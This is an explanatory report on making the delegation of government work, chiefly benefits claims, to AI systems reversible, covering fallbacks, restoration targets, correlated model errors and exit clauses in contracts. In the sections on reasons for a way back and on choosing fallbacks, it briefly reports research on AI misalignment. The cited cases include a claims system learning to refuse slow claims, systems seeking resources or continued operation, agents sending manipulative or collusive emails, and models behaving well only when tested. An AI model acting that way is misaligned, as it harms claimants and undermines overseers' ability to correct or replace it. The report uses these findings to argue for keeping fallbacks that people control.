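# Designing reversible delegation of government functions to AI

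## What reversible delegation means and why it is proposed

Deciding who qualifies for a benefit is routine government work. A claims officer reads an application, checks income and household details against the rules, asks for missing papers, decides the claim and writes to the applicant with the reasons. If the applicant appeals, another officer reviews the file. The agency relies on its staff, manuals and files to do this work.

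When an AI system decides claims, the agency still answers for the results, but much of the working knowledge moves into the model a supplier trained, the instructions that fit it to local law, and the connections to tax records and the payment system. Officers move to difficult cases or to other jobs. A misreading of a rule that might once have been limited to one officer's cases can now affect every case. Some US states have begun with a narrower task. Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in software that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually pay part of the benefits themselves, which gives them a reason to automate further.

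*Reversible delegation* means handing a function to an AI system so that the government can take it back within a stated time and at a bearable cost. The *fallback* is whatever does the work after the AI system is withdrawn, whether an earlier version, another supplier's model, simpler software or people. *Restoration time* is the time from the system's withdrawal until the fallback delivers a stated level of service.

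The idea also appears outside government. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, treats delegation as reversible when the team can reassign the work to people "without friction or stigma". According to the framework, organisations under pressure to produce tend to delegate more and more, so moving work back should be an ordinary decision. A benefits agency also needs the time and cost limits, because its claimants still have to pay rent during the transfer. Taking the function back does not undo past decisions, so a family that lost its home after being wrongly refused benefits needs a separate remedy.

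### Three requirements

Taking a function back requires three things, and an agency can have any of them without the others:

- Legal authority to stop: a named person or body has the power to take the system out of use.
- Technical means to stop: someone can cut the system off from new cases, records and payments.
- A fallback: someone or something can do the work afterwards.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, describes two hypothetical hospitals. At one, an oversight committee can order an AI system suspended, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. At the other, switching to another system would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider evidence against the present one. The technical means can be missing too. Suppose a minister has the authority to suspend a claims system and enough officers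 remain to process the claims, but the supplier built the system into the software that sends out payments. Switching it off would then stop payments to people whose claims nobody disputes.

An agency can have good technical controls but too few people. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop (a person who checks the system's work) was "untenable" for lack of resources. Rojas wanted AI agents with minimal privileges on continuously monitored networks. Those controls would help the department stop an agent, but they would not supply anyone to do the agent's work. Rojas's view was that of one official, and an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop.

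Keeping a human post on the organisation chart is weak evidence that people could take the work back. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that a person may stay formally in the loop while their practical ability to supervise or recover the work changes. The paper proposes aiming for "governable dependence", which people can observe and which preserves the human abilities a role still needs. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that once people mainly review actions a machine proposes, they may remain legally responsible while the system has effective control.

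### Changing supplier, returning work to people, ending the function

A government that wants an AI system out has several routes, and each makes different demands.

Changing supplier frees the agency from one company, but the work stays automated and the agency depends on AI as much as before. It needs its data in a usable form and a second system that can do the job, but it may need few claims officers. The move can still take a lot of work. According to Tran, moving an essential service away from a cloud provider may involve rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding fine-tuned models (models given extra training for the task) and retraining staff.

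Returning the work to people requires enough trained officers, records they can read, and rules they can apply without the system. This takes longer to prepare, but it is the only option that still works if the problem affects AI models generally.

Ending the function means that the government stops performing it entirely. An agency might drop an automated fraud score that it added last year without having to replace it, but it cannot stop deciding claims while the law entitles people to a benefit. Tran's list of options includes "ending an application while maintaining the underlying service". This differs from ending the function because the agency must still provide the service without the software, so it needs a fallback.

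### How far governments have gone

The United States publishes unusually detailed figures on government use of AI because federal agencies must list their uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% rise, from 1,757 to 3,611. The growth rates differ because Brookings' percentages imply a higher 2024 total, about 2,130 uses.

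Most of these uses do not decide anything about a citizen. Agencies classed 445 as high-impact, meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. Where agencies gave the stage of development, nearly 60% of uses were at the pilot stage or earlier. For those, an agency can still plan how to reverse the delegation before the old way of working is gone. The deployed uses are less reassuring, because more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some of the required information on risk measures. Contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed uses whose development agencies described.

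The United Arab Emirates plans to move much faster. In April 2026 its government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the change. According to Dubai Media Office, the first four agents followed in May, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. These are a small part of the 50% target.

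### Reasons for wanting a way back

The most obvious reason to make delegation reversible is that AI can make mistakes. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said in July 2026 that AI would not replace claims processors. It also reports that a member of Congress said some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology. If such errors proved systematic, the department would need to stop using the tool and keep paying veterans.

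Being able to stop an AI system quickly is more valuable when the system handles many cases. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* argues that individually low-risk actions add up to a serious risk of irreversible loss once a system takes enough of them. For example, if each case independently has a one-in-a-million chance of such a loss, the chance of at least one loss in a million cases is 63%.

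Court rulings can also force an agency to reverse a delegation. In The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, law professor Michael Karanicolas warns that one ruling against an AI-based enforcement action could taint years of enforcement that used the same method. He advises agencies that automate key functions to also plan for retiring their AI systems.

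Suppliers can fail, raise prices or lose access to what they need. Tran notes that export controls and supply disruptions can remove options with little warning, and that a domestically hosted model may still depend on foreign chips, tools or updates. Buying from a domestic supplier therefore does not guarantee that a government can easily switch. A government may also break with a supplier, as in the US withdrawal from Anthropic's Claude models.

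Elections are another reason to make delegation reversible. A new government may want claims decided under different rules or with less AI, and voters expect it to be able to make those changes. Policy on AI itself also changes quickly. The Trump administration repealed its predecessor's executive order on AI on its first day in office and replaced the main policy memo for agencies within three months.

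Public opinion could shift as well. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed about 1,200 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Average trust in government was 3.21 after a description of people doing the work and 3.71 after a description of AI that stressed its benefits. When the text added that the state would come to depend on AI and lose human expertise, trust fell below 3.21, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The experiment measured reactions to a description of dependence, so it is evidence about whether voters might demand a reversal, not about whether a government could carry one out.

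The last reason is misalignment: an AI system may pursue aims other than those of the elected authority it serves. Wuttke and colleagues observe that a system's outputs can diverge from the goals of whoever delegated the task because of biased training data, errors in the model's specification or a badly defined objective. For example, if an agency rewards a claims system for closing files quickly, the system might learn to refuse claims that take a long time to process.

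*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a capable system may find more resources, continued operation or greater freedom of action useful for almost any task, even if nobody gave it those goals. Whether this happens depends on the system and its constraints, and the paper does not claim that every capable AI will seek power. It also describes how humans could slowly and permanently lose influence without any single disaster. AI systems gain authority over important decisions, people lose the ability to direct affairs, and then they lose any realistic means of regaining it.

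Reversible delegation aims to block the final step on that route. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone does not lead to the end state, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They argue conditionally and give no probability. Their argument matters for choosing a fallback, because if two suppliers' models share a fault, switching between them will not remove it. An agency worried about misalignment therefore needs people or simple software in reserve.

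One possible reply is that AI may prove easier to supervise than the human bodies that legislatures already delegate to. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that other branches of government struggle to oversee expert agencies, and suggests that inspecting a model's workings and monitoring its written reasoning could give fuller assurance of legitimacy. Better inspection would help a government notice a divergence early, but the government would still need an alternative to switch to.

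### Lost capacity and the reversibility threshold

All these reasons assume that a government that wants a function back will be able to run it. Wuttke and colleagues argue that this ability shrinks as automation succeeds. When governments replace human administrative capacity with automated systems, delegation becomes harder to reverse because the expertise is gone and the money is already spent. In this pattern, which they call "failure by success", early efficiency gains encourage wider use and hide the growing dependence.

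Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a *reversibility threshold*: a point beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer restore lost human capacity. Past it, rebuilding would cost so much, for so long, that institutions choosing between people and a highly capable AI system would never fund it. The setting is a future with artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The model's central equation is short:

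C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

C is the human capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations. D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, δ is the yearly loss of capacity that delegation causes, and α is a further loss that applies only when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year, and less than half remains after four years. The simulated institutions cross the threshold after 15 to 20 years. They take 40 to 50 years if the assumed losses are slower, and 8 to 12 if they are faster.

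The dates deserve little weight. Sahoo took the loss rates from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and memory, and the historical check uses US federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. The equation also has no term for hiring or retraining, so capacity can never rise, and the model largely assumes the irreversibility it is meant to explain.

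Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, include relearning in their model. People gain skill by practising, faster if they already have some, and forget in proportion to how much they delegate. Someone who has lost almost all their skill therefore relearns extremely slowly, even after the AI has gone. In the simulations, skill drops sharply when AI reaches about 85% of expert human ability. People keep more than four-fifths of their skill when AI is below 80%, but only about a sixth when it is at 90%.

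Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, using one observation for each, and they acknowledge that such a fit cannot test the model. By their conversion of benchmark scores, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023, but exam results are a poor guide to whether the staff of a claims office can still do their job. An agency can also recruit people who learned the work elsewhere, which the model barely allows for. Recruitment stops helping if every agency has automated the same work and nobody learns it any more.

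Both papers are theoretical, and neither includes data from an agency that handed work to AI and then tried to take it back. They give a reason to expect that waiting makes reversal harder, but they don't support an estimate of how many years an official has left to do it.

### Retained option value

Tran says a government should try to keep *retained option value*, meaning the practical scope to change course after it has committed resources. The term resembles one from finance, but Tran uses it qualitatively. The options may include modifying the system, moving to another provider or going back to a process with less technology. Whether an alternative is feasible depends on the decision, the acceptable level of service, the available resources and the time horizon. For example, paper forms might be a feasible fallback for 200 claims a week but not for 20,000.

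Tran notes that keeping options open may lower short-term efficiency, since it involves staff continuity, interfaces that work with other systems, migration tests and service fallbacks, and accepts that no government can remove every dependency. Tran considers a list of alternative vendors or a contractual right to terminate weak evidence that an option is real. Better evidence includes a tested export or migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who still have the expertise.

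## Deciding what must be restored, how fast and by whom

A tested migration or a funded plan is useful evidence only if someone has first specified what the alternative must deliver. Before it signs a contract, an agency should set figures for the minimum service, the longest tolerable interruption and the restoration time for each function it hands over. Continuity planners, who prepare organisations for fires, floods and computer failures, already use such figures, and UK financial regulators require banks to set similar ones.

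### The three figures

- Minimum service is the lowest level of service the agency will accept during a disruption. Mid Sussex District Council's *Business Continuity Policy*, an English local authority's plan, calls it the "minimum business continuity objective".
- The longest tolerable interruption is the time until the harm from a missing service becomes unacceptable. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute, uses the term "maximum tolerable downtime".
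- Restoration time ends when the fallback delivers this minimum service. The nearest term in NIST's guide is "recovery time objective", which applies to a computer system.

According to NIST, the recovery time must normally be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because staff also need time to process the work that piled up. If claimants can wait ten days and clearing the delayed claims takes four, the fallback has to be running within six.

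The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022), which sets out what the UK regulator expects of banks and insurers, suggests a way to find the longest tolerable interruption. A firm assumes that a service is unavailable for a given period, judges the harm, and repeats this with longer periods until the harm becomes intolerable. The firm must assume that the disruption will happen, whatever its cause or probability, so it can't justify a looser limit by arguing that its supplier is very unlikely to fail. The limit must also hold at peak times, and the firm remains responsible for meeting it even when a third party runs the service. Every limit includes a length of time, and a firm may add a minimum share of normal capacity, such as "never below 20% for more than a week".

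An official also has to decide whose harm counts. The Prudential Regulation Authority is mainly concerned with the soundness of the firm and the financial system. Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience* gives the definition used by the UK's conduct regulator, which also counts "intolerable harm" to clients. That definition suits a benefits agency better, because the agency loses little when payments stop. NIST advises balancing the cost of an outage against the cost of faster recovery, but an agency that counts only its own costs will choose a slow, cheap fallback and leave claimants to bear the remaining harm.

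Continuity planning assumes that disruptions are temporary. According to NIST's guide, US agencies must resume their essential functions within 12 hours and be able to sustain them at another site for up to 30 days, after which they return to normal operations. But an AI system withdrawn after a court ruling or a change of government may never be reinstated, so the agency should also state how long the fallback must last.

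### Which functions come first

An agency with dozens of automated functions cannot restore them all at once. It can rank them by how much harm a delay does and how hard a wrong decision is to undo:

- For emergency food payments, delay does serious harm but the agency can correct most mistakes. A rough fallback will do if it starts quickly. Staff might pay after a basic check and recover overpayments later.
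- When a child may be in danger at home, both delay and error can do lasting harm. The agency needs qualified people on call.
- Revoking a professional licence can often wait, but a wrong decision may end a career. The agency can suspend the function until it has a reliable fallback. The Prudential Regulation Authority likewise accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot trust the underlying data.
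- Residents' parking permits can wait a few weeks, and an official can easily correct a mistake. A slow, cheap fallback is enough.

One function may need several recovery targets, because granting a benefit late and stopping it wrongly do different kinds of harm, and some claimants can wait much longer than others. Agencies also need to compare their plans. If four of them use the same model, its withdrawal affects all four, and each may be counting on the same temporary staff.

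### An invented example: 10,000 claims a week

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a week, 2,000 of them urgent because the claimant has no money for food or rent. Before automation, 400 caseworkers each decided 25 claims a week. The agency then gave the work to an AI system and kept 60 caseworkers, who together can decide 1,500 claims a week.

If the agency withdraws the system with no other fallback, 8,500 claims a week go undecided. If caseworkers took claims in order of arrival, they would decide only about 300 urgent ones in the first week and leave 1,700 waiting. Even if they worked only on urgent claims, they would fall another 500 behind every week.

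| Weeks after withdrawal | All undecided claims | Undecided urgent claims, if caseworkers take only those |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,500 | 500 |
| 4 | 34,000 | 2,000 |
| 12 | 102,000 | 6,000 |
| 26 | 221,000 | 13,000 |

The backlog also outlasts the interruption. If all 400 caseworkers were rehired after 12 weeks, they would only keep pace with new claims. A replacement system that could decide 15,000 claims a week would take more than 20 weeks to clear the 102,000 that had accumulated.

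The agency aims to decide all urgent claims from the first week. That means 2,000 decisions a week, a fifth of normal output, and more in a winter when urgent claims rise. Meanwhile, 8,000 routine claims join the queue each week, so this target can only be a first stage. The agency also needs a limit on how long routine claimants may wait.

### Four fallbacks and the failures they cover

The right fallback depends on why the agency withdrew the system.

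| Reason for withdrawal | Earlier version | Another supplier's model | Rule-based software | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update | Yes | Yes | Simple cases | Yes |
| The supplier fails or the government bans it | Only if the agency can lawfully run it alone | Yes | Simple cases | Yes |
| A fault common to many models | No | Doubtful | Simple cases | Yes |
| A court requires human decisions | No | No | No | Yes |
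| Loss of the agency's case records | No | No | No | Only with readable copies |

An earlier version of a model is usually the quickest to restore, because the agency has already connected and used it. In June 2026, after a U.S. export control order, Anthropic said it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). By 1 July, it was expected to reactivate them (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The order named those two products, so a customer with an older Claude model ready could in principle have used it for the two and a half weeks. In February, by contrast, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology altogether (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*), so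 an older model from the same company would not have helped them.

An earlier version may also behave quite differently from the current one. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often AI agents in a commerce experiment sent emails containing false claims, manipulation or proposals to collude. The rates varied far more between versions of one company's models (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points) than between company averages (2.2 points). Some models had small samples, so their ranking is unreliable, but an agency still has to test the exact version it would restore.

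An agency that loses its AI supplier can switch to another supplier's model, but the switch can take months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report that cites the BBC, the Pentagon stopped using Claude in October, eight months after it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems. The Pentagon could keep using Claude during those months, but an agency that loses its model overnight would have to restore service without it. A second supplier makes a short restoration time possible only if the agency has already connected and tested the second model.

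Rule-based software applies fixed conditions. It might approve a claim when the stated income matches the tax record and falls below the limit, and pass everything else to a person. It has no training data, so it cannot inherit a language model's flaws directly, but an AI system may have written its code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) tested whether several AI-written programs for the same task fail independently. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote the whole group.

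In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same program, which uses radar data to decide whether to authorise a missile launch. Those programs had often failed on the same inputs. This time AI coding agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A badly drafted benefit rule could mislead an AI system, a programmer and a caseworker in the same way, so clarifying the rules improves every fallback.

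People cover the widest range of failures, but they are slow and the agency has to pay them even while the AI system is working, which is the main argument for a second AI system.

### Why a second AI system looks better

In the example, a second supplier's model could take over all 10,000 claims, while the remaining caseworkers could take only 1,500. Keeping the model in reserve would cost little, and its performance wouldn't decline through lack of practice. If AI decides claims more accurately than people did, returning the work to people would also lead to more wrong decisions.

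Supporters of this option can add that similar errors often don't matter. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the replacement system only has to be about as good as the old one. Similarity is a problem if the agency withdrew the old system because of its mistakes or because it no longer trusted the system's aims.

### Evidence that models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An agency that wants two accurate models is therefore more likely to end up with two that make similar errors.

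The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants were presumably weak, but the result suggests that a person wrongly rejected by one model cannot count on a fairer result from another.

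Legal questions are closer to benefits work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

People seem to differ more from one another than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. It tested older models such as GPT-4o on forecasting, so the size of the gap may be different for newer models or for casework.

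Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects correlation to shared mistakes:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, the first will refuse 100 out of 1,000. The second would also refuse 10 of those 100 if the errors were independent, but 37 if the correlation were 0.3.

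Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge true and false statements, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. The share depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so a second model from a different family may not help if it is less accurate.

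The evidence on shared aims is thinner. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the measured values of the most capable models cluster together across model families, though similar values need not be bad ones. Bad values could spread through training on another model's text, which can pass on traits that the text does not show. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained models on paraphrases by a model instructed to love a certain animal. The trained models' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference spread even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that in the original experiments on this effect, the two models had to share a base model or already behave alike. Two suppliers who build separately are therefore less exposed, though an agency may not be able to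 find out how separately they build.

### Can an agency test for independence?

Defenders of the second AI system reply that an agency can measure how independent two systems are before relying on them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers from each pair of models compressed together. Poor joint compression indicates that two models write differently. After controlling for accuracy and meaning, pairs that compressed poorly shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen by this method gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability, so most of the wrong answers remained. The method needs only the models' outputs, so an agency could use it to shortlist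 suppliers.

For a direct test, officials can run both models on the agency's past claims whose correct outcomes they know, and count the claims that both get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that no method of choosing between models' answers can produce a correct answer when all of them are wrong. An agency with several reserve models should count joint failures across all its models directly, because comparing models in pairs can understate them. In Chen's study, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, against 2.3% predicted from the pairs. Even with 330 problems, the plausible range was 3.0% to 8.1%, so a few dozen past claims would be far too few.

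Gorbett and colleagues propose a consistency check for new claims, where nobody yet knows the right answer. Officials ask each model separately whether a household qualifies and whether it does not. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made an error. The check cannot detect errors when both models give consistent but wrong answers. The researchers also trained a detector for shared errors, which worked fairly well on familiar kinds of questions and much worse on new ones.

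These tests can justify using a second AI system when a supplier fails or an update goes wrong. They protect only weakly against misalignment, because a model may behave well on test cases and differently in use, and an agency cannot test situations it has not thought of.

The agency in the example could therefore keep a second supplier's model ready for all 10,000 claims, and a separate fallback in case it stops trusting AI models in general. In that fallback, 60 caseworkers would decide 1,500 urgent claims a week, and rule-based software would have to settle the other 500 urgent claims safely. If the software could not, the agency would need at least 20 more people who can do the work, before allowing for sickness, turnover and lost practice.

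## Exit clauses and data portability in contracts

A second model and 20 extra caseworkers are of little use if the first supplier holds the claims files and has no duty to hand them over. An *exit clause* sets out how the customer may leave the contract and what help the supplier must give. *Data portability* is the ability to take data out of one system in a form that another system or a person can use. An agency has to negotiate both before it signs, while the supplier still wants the business.

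An agency that neglects exit clauses and data portability risks lock-in, where the cost of leaving keeps it with a supplier it would otherwise drop. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency pays £4 for each of its 520,000 claims a year, and leaving would cost £1.56 million. Over a three-year renewal, the supplier could charge up to £1 more per claim than an equally good rival before switching would save the agency money. If better exit terms cut the cost of leaving to £520,000, that margin falls to about 33p, so a good exit clause can save money even if the agency never uses it.

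### The parts of an exit clause

Most contracts let a customer leave when the supplier breaks the terms. An agency may also need to leave a supplier that has done nothing wrong, because a court has ruled against automated decisions or a new government wants less AI. It therefore needs the right to terminate all or part of the service without giving a reason. A benefits agency, for example, might stop using the model to refuse claims but keep using it to sort the post. The right is worth little if the agency must still pay the fees for the remaining years. AI suppliers also retire old models, so the agency should be free to leave if the replacement fails the agency's tests.

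The agency and the supplier should have different notice periods. The agency may need to stop using the system within hours, while the supplier should give enough notice for the agency to replace it. If buying a new system takes nine months and connecting it takes three, a supplier that can withdraw on 90 days' notice could leave the agency without a system for about nine months.

The contract should require the supplier to keep the service running at a stated standard until the replacement delivers the minimum service. The standard matters because a company that is losing a customer has little reason to keep its best engineers on the account. The duty should continue during a dispute over fees, when a supplier is most tempted to cut off access. It can't help if the supplier is insolvent, if a government order stops the supplier from serving the agency, or if the agency no longer trusts the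 system. In all three cases the agency needs a fallback that is ready to start, and in an insolvency it may also need a deposit of the supplier's own materials.

Knowledge transfer means teaching the agency and the next supplier how the system works, which takes more than documents. The claims system might include an instruction to ignore occasional gifts from relatives, added because an appeal tribunal once overturned a refusal on that point. A new team that doesn't know the history may delete the instruction as unnecessary. The contract should therefore reserve a number of hours with the people who built the system. Suppliers may object to briefing a competitor. One answer is for the agency's own staff to attend the sessions and pass on what the successor needs, which also keeps some of the knowledge inside the agency.

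The contract should fix the supplier's prices for exit help in advance: daily rates for engineers, any charge for exporting data, and the fee for extending the service by a month. Once the agency announces that it is leaving, it cannot shop around for help that only the current supplier can give.

The supplier should destroy its copies of the agency's data, including backups, and certify that it has done so, but only after the agency has loaded the data elsewhere and checked it. Deleting too early could destroy evidence that a claimant needs for an appeal. Models trained on the data are harder to deal with, because nobody can reliably remove one family's records from a trained model. It is simpler for the contract to forbid the supplier to train its general models on the agency's data, and to require it to delete any model tuned for the agency.

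An exit plan turns these rights into tasks with deadlines and named people responsible for them. It should list every other company the service depends on, since a claims system may run on one firm's model, another's cloud and a third's document scanner. The agency should receive the plan in the first months of the contract, update it whenever the system changes, and test it, at least by exporting real data and loading them into another system. Tying a payment to a successful test gives the supplier a reason to cooperate.

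### What the agency must own and be able to export

Ownership and export are separate problems. An agency may own its claims records but have no practical way to extract them, or it may be able to download instructions that it has no right to give to another company. It needs both the legal rights and a practical means of export for at least five kinds of material.

| Material | Why a successor needs it | What to check |
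|---|---|---|
| Case data | To decide open claims and answer appeals | Attached documents, and links between a claim and earlier decisions |
| Prompts and instructions | To apply local rules in the same way | Earlier versions, with dates and reasons for changes |
| Test sets | To judge whether the replacement is good enough | The correct answers, and who decided them |
| Logs | To trace errors and correct past decisions | The model version and the documents it used each time |
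| Tuning data | To train another model for the same task | Examples that the supplier's staff wrote or corrected |

Prompts and tuning examples are the most likely to cause an ownership dispute, because the supplier's engineers may have written them and the agency's caseworkers corrected the drafts. The contract should say that the agency owns anything made specifically for its service. It should also let the agency use the old system's outputs to test and train a new one, because AI companies' standard terms often forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models.

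The supplier will normally keep the underlying model. With good tuning data, the agency can adapt another company's model, though the result will not behave identically. The agency should keep part of its test set away from the supplier. A supplier that has seen every test case can adjust its system to fit those cases, and the agency would then compare any replacement against an inflated score.

### Why an open format may still be unusable

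An open format is one whose specification anyone can use, such as a plain table or a structured text file. It ensures that other software can open the file, but not that anyone can understand the contents. If the benefits agency receives a table in which 40,000 claims have the status "7", it needs the supplier's list of codes to know whether those claimants are waiting for a decision or have been refused.

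Connections between files are just as easy to lose. If claims, letters and payslips are in separate files without shared reference numbers, a caseworker can't tell which payslip supports which claim. The logs may show that the model consulted "guidance, section 4" but not which version, even though the guidance has since changed twice.

Some material depends on a particular model. Many AI systems find relevant documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. One model's embeddings generally don't work with another, so the agency needs the original text to compute new ones. Prompts are readable anywhere, but engineers adjust them to suit a particular model, and the same wording may produce different decisions on a new one.

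An export also goes out of date. If loading and checking the data takes two weeks, 20,000 new claims will arrive in that time and many older ones will change. The contract should therefore require a full export followed by smaller updates until cutover, when the new system's output takes effect.

An agency can test an export by giving it to people who have never used the supplier's system. They should be able to find a claim, see why the system reached its decision, and finish processing a claim that is still open. If they need the supplier's help, the agency learns what is missing while the supplier is still obliged to provide it.

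### What current rules and templates require

Governments have written many of these terms into rules and standard contracts, but only some of them bind anyone automatically.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Effective 1 October 2025 | Binds federal agencies when they buy AI |
| US General Services Administration's AI clause | Draft published March 2026 | Binds a supplier only if its contract includes the clause |
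| UK Model Services Contract | Standing template | Binds the parties that sign it |
| EU Data Act | Applies from 12 September 2025 | Binds providers of cloud and similar services by law |
| EU model clauses for buying AI | Updated March 2025 | Voluntary |

The main US instrument is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director to the heads of federal agencies. Its effect on contracts depends on whether its provisions are read as directions or recommendations. *Trump Administration Issues Guidance on Use, Deployment and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, states that the memo directs agencies to avoid lock-in through measures such as knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear ownership terms. An analysis on JD Supra, a legal news site, describes similar provisions,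 along with transparent pricing, as recommendations for agencies' invitations to bid. On either reading, an agency has to turn general headings into precise duties. For example, the memo does not specify how many days the benefits agency's supplier must keep working after termination.

The memo was still in effect in May 2026, when the OECD's policy database entry *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) described it as guidance to agencies. A December 2025 memo, M-26-04, added requirements on the political neutrality of language models without replacing it. The executive order behind M-26-04 contains an unusual exit term that makes the supplier pay for decommissioning if an agency terminates because the supplier broke the neutrality rules and failed to correct the breach. An agency could use the same term for other serious breaches.

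Agencies have had trouble obtaining such terms. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, says federal purchasing has long had difficulty securing the necessary data rights and increasing competition, and that these problems also affect AI. The General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing contracts for other agencies, tried to standardise the terms in its March 2026 draft. Under the draft, the government would own its data and custom work, and suppliers could not train other models on government data. Suppliers would also have to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, a requirement over which the Pentagon and Anthropic had just fallen out.

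The UK template is more detailed on how to exit a contract. Its exit schedule requires the supplier to deliver an exit plan within three months of the start, keep registers of the assets and contracts used for the service, name an exit manager, and help with the transition if the authority asks. The UK government designed the template for large outsourcing and technology contracts, so a buyer of AI has to add prompts, test sets and tuning data to the registers.

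The EU Data Act gives customers rights that a provider cannot remove by contract. A provider can require at most two months' notice of a switch. It then has 30 days to complete the transition, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the transition. The customer may extend the transition once, and has at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching, although they may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

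These rights have gaps that matter for AI. The data a customer can export exclude the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, and a provider could argue that this exclusion covers its prompts and tuning examples. Services built mainly to one customer's specification are exempt from several of the duties, and these may include the systems an agency finds hardest to replace. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exemptions for customised services under older contracts, so a buyer should check the current text.

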